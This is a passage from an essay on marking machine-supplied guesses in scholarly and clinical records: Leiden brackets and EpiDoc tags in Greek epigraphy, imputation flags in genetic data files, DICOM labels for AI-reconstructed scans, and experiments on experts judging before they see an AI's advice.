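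Specialists are also unlikely to notice on their own when a model's success rate has changed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which an AI system became less reliable as 48 physicians worked with it. Their trust fell somewhat, but only six reported the decline unprompted, and 18 did so when asked about changes. To know whether a model's answers at 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time, a laboratory has to keep records and redo the reliability table.

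Agarwal and colleagues instead conclude from their X-ray experiment that the model's probability should be used to decide who judges a case. They estimate that the best combination of the radiologists' own assessments and the AI's predictions would have outperformed the AI alone, with an area under the curve of 0.88 against 0.85. Radiologists did not combine them well, so for most patients it was best to leave the decision to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Choosing between the two requires a probability that separates easy cases from hard ones, which the skin-photograph models did not provide.

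## Marks and working procedures that keep the guess visible

A confidence figure is useful only to a reader who can see which parts of a record were filled in. Editors of Greek texts mark single letters, geneticists flag positions in a data file, and scanners label only the whole image, if anything.

### One line of Greek, sign by sign

Editors of inscriptions and papyri use the Leiden conventions, a set of signs that scholars agreed on in that city in the early 1930s. The title of PHerc. 139 shows how they work. Angelotti and colleagues print the author's name as Φ̣ι[λοδ]ή̣μου, "of Philodemus". Suppose that the papyrus had broken off after the next word, περὶ ("on"), and nobody knew what the book was about. The editors would then print:

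Φ̣ι[λοδ]ή̣μου περὶ [- - -]

| Printed | What survives | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ι and μου | legible letters | secure reading |
| Φ̣ and ή̣ | ink that could belong to more than one letter | doubtful reading |
| [λοδ] | nothing | restoration |
| [- - -] | nothing, and the length is unknown | gap left open |

If the gap had room for exactly four letters, the length of θεῶν ("gods"), the editors could print four dots in the brackets instead of dashes.

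In *Conventions in Editing*, a guide for epigraphers, Dow (1969) says that editors should judge each letter by its strokes alone when deciding whether to put a dot under it. Athenian decrees often contain the formula ἔδοξεν, "it was resolved", and nobody doubts the word when one letter is damaged. But if the middle of the omicron has worn away, the remaining circle could also come from a theta, so the omicron needs a dot. A damaged letter needs no dot if its remaining strokes fit only one letter. Dow also says that a letter with any visible stroke must stay outside the brackets.

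Editors use the dots inconsistently. Youtie found it difficult, if not impossible, for papyrologists to agree on which letters to dot, and wrote that one person's choices could change from day to day. When two editors agree on the words but not on the dots, he advised giving more weight to the agreement than to the disagreement. He also warned that lines without any dots had often turned out to be wrong.

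### What may go inside the brackets

The conventions had a sign for a doubtful reading but none for a doubtful restoration. Dow estimated that more letters of Greek inscriptions are lost than survive, so editors face this problem constantly. He described two extreme solutions.

Johannes Kirchner, who edited many Athenian inscriptions, generally printed only restorations he considered certain and left the others to his commentary. This makes the text safe but awkward to use, and Dow noted that students ended up pencilling the conjectures back in. In a 1940 book, Benjamin Meritt argued that editors should print conjectures in the text if they fitted the space, even when the exact wording was doubtful, because a continuous text is easier to follow and the brackets protect the reader. His collaborator Malcolm McGregor agreed but conceded that editors needed "a method of distinguishing between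 established and tentative restoration", though he hesitated to suggest another bracket or colour of ink.

Dow objected that Meritt's practice makes certain and speculative restorations look identical, so readers have to repeat the editor's work. In one inscription, Meritt had read the end of a man's name as "-khimenes", and another scholar restored the whole as "Erkhimenes". Dow found no such name in the reference books, then checked a paper impression of the stone and saw that Meritt had misread a kappa as a chi. The name was Alkimenes, which is well attested. Other readers avoid this work by rejecting every restoration. Dow mentions a historian who accepted "only what is on the stone" from Meritt's edition of the Athenian tribute lists.

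Mistakes in restored formulas do little harm, but restorations can also assert facts. For the tribute list of 443/2 BC, Meritt and his co-editors restored 18 lines of cities and payments of which no letter or numeral survives. Dow thought these cities had very probably paid. But a drought or local unrest could have reduced any of the sums, and the restored list would not show it.

Dow proposed adding a small raised question mark to the brackets when a restoration was only probable. Plain brackets would mean that it was beyond reasonable doubt, and weaker suggestions would go in the commentary. "Alliance", at 46%, would go in the commentary. He expected some editors to complain about the look of the page, and replied that they preferred "probable deception of many readers to typographical infelicity". He also hoped that having to choose would push editors to explain their reasons.

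### The same brackets in a digital edition

Digital editions can hold more information than a printed bracket. Many editors encode inscriptions and papyri with EpiDoc, a set of rules for labelling parts of a text so that software can process them. Tupman (2026), in *Editorial restoration*, gives this example of a tentatively restored name:

`Bon<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">ifatius</supplied>`

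The label "supplied" shows that the editor added the letters. "Reason" is compulsory and distinguishes, for example, letters lost to damage from letters the carver left out. "Cert" is optional and marks low certainty. Software displays a low-certainty restoration as Bon[ifatius?] in one house style and puts the question mark in parentheses in another. Any editor can therefore record Dow's distinction. But a restoration without "cert" may come from an editor who was sure or from one who never used the label, and "low" could describe a 46% guess or a 5% one.

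Editors can also record where a restoration came from. *Parallel Text* (Bodard, Vanderbilt and Tupman, 2025) describes a label for words restored from another copy of the same text. Most printed styles underline these words, much as they do letters that an earlier editor saw but that have since disappeared. The digital file distinguishes the two, but the printed page may not. The difference matters because someone once read the lost letters on the object itself, while the words from the other copy may never have appeared there in that form.

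In the general scheme behind EpiDoc, another label, "resp", records the person responsible for a conjecture, according to the Text Encoding Initiative's *Supplied text*. An editor who adopted a suggestion from Ithaca could name the model in that label. Developers could then leave such restorations out of later training collections.

### Flags in genetic data files

Geneticists can store the uncertainty of each completion, but they don't always do it. The program Beagle writes its results in the Variant Call Format, a table with one row for each position in the genome. The program's manual, *Beagle 5.3* (Browning, 2022), lists the fields. In an invented example, Beagle gives each of a person's two copies of a chromosome a 60% chance of carrying a variant.

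| Field | Value in the example | Describes | Written by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT, the genotype | two copies | one person | yes |
| DS, the expected count | 1.2 | one person | yes |
| GP, the genotype probabilities | none 16%, one 48%, two 36% | one person | no |
| DR2, the estimated quality | 0.8 | the position | yes |
| IMP, the imputation flag | present | the position | yes |

Beagle picks the likelier letter for each chromosome copy separately, so the genotype field here reports two copies of the variant, although the person more probably has one. Browning notes that this can occasionally happen. A researcher who reads only the genotype field would treat a 36% guess as a result, and Beagle omits the probabilities that would reveal the problem unless someone asks for them.

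The IMP flag also applies to a whole position rather than to each person's genotype. Suppose a chip failed to read one position in 100 of 10,000 people. Beagle fills in those 100 genotypes but probably doesn't flag the position as imputed, because the chip measured it in the other 9,900. This is like an editor printing a few restored letters without brackets in an otherwise well-preserved text. IMPUTE2's manual page *Output file options* warns that filling such gaps might cause "subtle problems" when researchers later test variants for links with disease.

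Different programs use different names for the same information. In *No INFO/info value in headers*, a question on a genetics forum, a researcher wanted to filter a file by quality score but could not find the score because the program Minimac4 had named it R2. Minimac4 also labels positions "IMPUTED" or "TYPED" where Beagle uses IMP, so software that looks for one program's flag may miss the other's. As a check, Minimac4 gives a second score for measured positions that shows how well it would have inferred them without seeing the measurements.

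Uncertainty can disappear when researchers convert the files. PLINK's *Introduction, downloads* (2025) explains that the program's own format stores the expected count but not the probabilities behind it:

| Copies | 0 | 1 | 2 | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 28% | 52% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Person B | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0.92 |

PLINK stores these two people identically. This hardly matters for a study that adds up counts over thousands of people, but it matters a great deal if a disease needs two copies, since A has a one-in-five chance of having both and B has no chance. The format used by EIGENSOFT and ADMIXTOOLS, packages popular in ancient-DNA research, can record only zero, one or two copies, or missing data. A researcher who converts imputed data to this format must either record each guess as a measurement or delete it.

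### Labels on reconstructed scans

Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which have a header with fields for the patient, the machine and the settings. Until recently the header had no field to show that software had removed metal artefacts, the streaks that implants cause in CT images. Such software replaces corrupted measurements or pixels with estimates.

A change proposal by DICOM (2026) pointed out this omission and suggested a yes-or-no field and a code for the type of algorithm, with "AI-Based" as one option. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026), part of the published standard, now contains such a group of fields. Within the group, the yes-or-no answer is required but the algorithm is optional, so a file can show that software removed artefacts without showing that a neural network did it.

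The standard is already stricter about compression that loses image detail. The header must keep a permanent record of it, and no later user may reset that record. A similar rule for detail added by AI would stop the label from disappearing when a hospital copies or reprocesses a scan.

The new fields cover only metal artefacts. For reconstruction in general, CT files have an optional text label for the algorithm. Another field separates "original" from "derived" images, but a model's reconstruction does not clearly belong to either category. DICOM advises developers that AI-generated images "likely should" count as derived. Yet a DICOM supplement on raw CT data, from around 2026, notes that the rules let some CT images count as original even though software calculates them from measurements at several X-ray energies. A manufacturer could reasonably call a reconstructed MRI scan original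 too, because it is the first picture anyone sees of the patient.

The label also applies to the whole image, whereas brackets mark single letters. But DICOM allows companion images. The same supplement defines a "noise map", which shows where a CT image is noisy, and a map of supplied detail could accompany a reconstructed scan in the same way.

A radiologist sees a header field only if the viewing program displays it. *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* reports that headers vary between manufacturers, software releases and hospitals. *The trust gap in generative medical imaging* (2026), a review, lists "provenance blindness" alongside automation bias among the human risks of generative imaging.

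Regulators mostly act before the scan. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that manufacturers in many countries need approval from a body such as the FDA before hospitals can use a reconstruction program. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, which concerns diagnostic programs, finds that the European Union requires providers to tell users they are dealing with AI, while internationally there is only ethical guidance. A hospital can satisfy such rules when it installs the program, without marking individual images. For journal images, *The IMAGE Statement* proposes that authors name any AI tool that enhanced the picture and describe what it contributed.

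### Links from the output to the source

Linking a guess to the evidence lets the reader check it, while a mark only warns the reader. Papyrologists can follow any point on the flattened surface of PHerc. 1667 back to the X-ray scan, but the ink there is too faint for them to check a stroke by eye. Dow similarly remarked that photographs of inscriptions tend to be inadequate exactly where the reading is difficult.

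The parallels that Aeneas retrieves are links of this kind, and the common imputation programs offer nothing similar. For a reconstructed scan, the nearest equivalent is a conventional reconstruction of the same data. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* advises radiologists to be ready to return to one when the model's image looks inconsistent with the raw data or their clinical expectations. They can do so only while the hospital still has the raw data.

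Scholars also need a way to refer to lost text. In an Athenian list of contributors, Kirchner left several completely illegible lines unnumbered. Dow argued that a line number should refer to a place on the stone, whether or not any letters survive there. Otherwise scholars cannot cite the gap, and a later reading in it disrupts the numbering. Geneticists and papyrologists working from scans avoid this problem because their coordinates do not depend on what anyone has read.

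### Where the marks fail

People remove marks because the marks get in the way of searching a database, translating a text or training a model. Some training collections also keep only the first restoration when an editor recorded several.

Scholars also drop brackets when they quote. In a 1909 encyclopedia article, Johannes Oehler quoted two inscriptions as mentioning "elected" court officials. Dow found that in one of them an earlier scholar had restored all but the last letter of the word, and that the editor Oehler cited in support had explicitly rejected the restoration. The officials were probably elected, but that inscription is not evidence for it.

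Marks can also be so common that readers stop noticing them. In 2024 the Duke Databank of Documentary Papyri had about 508,000 restorations in some 60,000 texts, an average of more than eight per text. In a genetic study that imputes over 95% of its variants, the imputation flag appears on nearly every row. A mark that separates doubtful completions from safe ones, like Dow's question mark, would appear less often and be more informative.

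### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Procedures can protect experts' judgement as they decide whether to accept a completion. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice: having them decide first, making them wait, and showing the advice only on request. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

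*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. Recording findings first did not make them slower.

Judging first can therefore replace overreliance with underreliance. The expert in the earlier table of 100 cases switched to the model's right answer 80% of the time and kept their own right answer 20% of the time when the model was wrong. Suppose judging first changed both figures to 60%. With these invented numbers, the expert would keep more right answers when the model is wrong but accept fewer of its corrections.

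| Material | Expert alone | Sees the model's answer at once | Judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, model right in 80 cases | 60 right | 76 right | 74 right |
| Unfamiliar, model right in 40 cases | 60 right | 44 right | 54 right |

The procedure loses two right answers on familiar material but saves ten on unfamiliar material. It makes most sense for unusual texts and patients, where the model is weakest, and less sense for the chest radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied, who already gave the AI too little weight.

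Nobody seems to have compared completing a text before seeing the model's output with completing it afterwards, and the Aeneas study had no group that saw the output straight away. Time may also matter more than it did for the veterinary radiologists, because an epigrapher who restores a text alone before opening the list loses the time the list would have saved.

Radiologists need a program to reconstruct a scan before they can judge it, but they could look at a conventional reconstruction before the AI one. Geneticists could choose the panel, the program and the quality cut-off before they see which variants are linked to a disease. Otherwise they may unintentionally keep the settings that give the result they hoped for.

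### Alternatives, reasons and second readers

Showing several alternatives has the most direct evidence from completions of any procedure, since students in the Ithaca study apparently gained from suggestions lower on the list. But no one tested a group that saw only one suggestion, and in the Bologna records a longer list added little for long gaps.

The case for requiring a written reason rests on argument. If the editor who printed "Erkhimenes" had needed to cite another person of that name, the search would have failed before publication instead of years later. An editor who accepts a model's suggestion would have to give a reason other than its rank in the model's list, such as a parallel or a surviving stroke. EpiDoc can already record these reasons. Writing them takes editors time, and some would probably use the same stock phrase every time, which would make the reason as easy to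 ignore as a bracket.

A second reader helps only to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each of two papyrologists would accept 30 of 100 wrong letters. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only nine of the same letters. Now suppose 20 of the letters are so convincing that everyone accepts them, and each reader independently accepts 10 of the other 80. Each still accepts 30, but both accept about 21 of the same letters. AI completions are likely to be closer to this second case, because a model tends to propose what an expert would expect.

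The Swedish mammography trial shows that a second human reader is not always necessary, but its radiologists were reading ordinary mammograms and had all the evidence. Two radiologists who read the same reconstructed MRI scan can agree on a false vessel because both have seen only the model's picture. To check the finding, one of them would need a different image, such as a conventional reconstruction or another sequence from the same examination.
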